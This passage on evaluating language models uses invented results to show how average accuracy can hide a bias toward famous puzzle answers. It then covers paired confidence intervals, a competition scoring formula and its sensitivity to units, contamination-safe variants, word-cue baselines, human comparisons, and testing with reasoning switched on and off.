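An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose that a test has ten famous puzzles, each with an altered version in which the famous answer is wrong. Three imaginary models answer all 20 questions. The last row is for a simple rule that always gives the famous answer:

| Invented results | Original right | Altered right | Average | Both right | Only original right | Only altered right |
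|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Model C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Famous-answer rule | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All three models average 80%. Model A is biased towards the famous answers, model B is inconsistent in no particular direction, and model C is consistent but can't solve two of the puzzles. If the test had used only the original puzzles, model A would have had the highest score, 100%.

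An evaluation should therefore report both a model's average accuracy and the number of items it gets right in every version. The second figure separates model C from A and B, but it doesn't separate A from B, because both got six. To separate those two, the evaluation also has to report how the discordant pairs split.

Ten items are too few to establish a bias. If a model had no bias, four discordant pairs would all fall on the same side one time in eight. With 100 items in the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 0, and the estimated loss of 40 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 50 points. An interval is more useful than a p-value alone, because it shows how large or small the effect could plausibly be. For matched pairs, a reasonable approximation in large samples is

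d = (n21 − n12) / n

SE = √(n12 + n21 − (n21 − n12)² / n) / n

and the interval runs from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE. Here n is the number of pairs, and n12 and n21 count the discordant ones, as in McNemar's test. For GPT-4 Turbo's loss of 19.4 points when Bob replaced Linda, the interval runs from 15.4 to 23.4.

It also helps to keep accuracy and bias as separate numbers. A 2026 competition on syllogisms combined them. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers used 960 syllogisms, balanced over the four combinations of validity and believability, and scored each system by

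score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Balancing the four groups is good practice, but the penalty for the content effect depends heavily on the units. A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 points scores 34 if the formula uses percentage points, far below the 80 scored by a system with 80% accuracy and no content effect. If the formula uses the fraction 0.05, the first system scores about 91 and ranks higher. Readers who see both the accuracy and the content effect can decide how much bias they will tolerate.

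The altered questions should be written after the model's training data was collected, because otherwise a good score could come from memory. The originals can be old and famous if the aim is to test for recall, but the variants have to be new, and rewording a puzzle from an old book isn't enough. Published variants can end up in the next model's training data, so an evaluator can keep the templates private and generate new questions for each model.

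A test of this kind also needs a baseline that uses only words, like the word-count classifier of Pacchiardi and colleagues, because even carefully constructed pairs can contain cues. If the altered versions tend to be longer or to contain "not" more often, a classifier can distinguish them from the originals by those cues alone.

Human participants should answer the same questions in the same format. If most people also choose the answer marked wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or people may share the error. A test of recall needs people who know the original puzzles, and a test of logic might compare people with and without training in it. The evaluator should also record how long participants take, because those who beat chance on the Wason task were the slowest.

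An evaluator should test each model with extended reasoning both on and off. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect was 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it wrote out its steps. For Qwen3-14B, the paper gives 0.213 and 0.014, although its accuracy figures imply 0.018 for the second. Someone who saw only the immediate answers would conclude that these models confuse truth with validity, while the answers with reasoning might suggest that the problem was nearly solved. Both results reflect how people use the models, since many applications turn reasoning off to save time and money. Reasoning can also make a model less robust. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typing errors with reasoning than without it.
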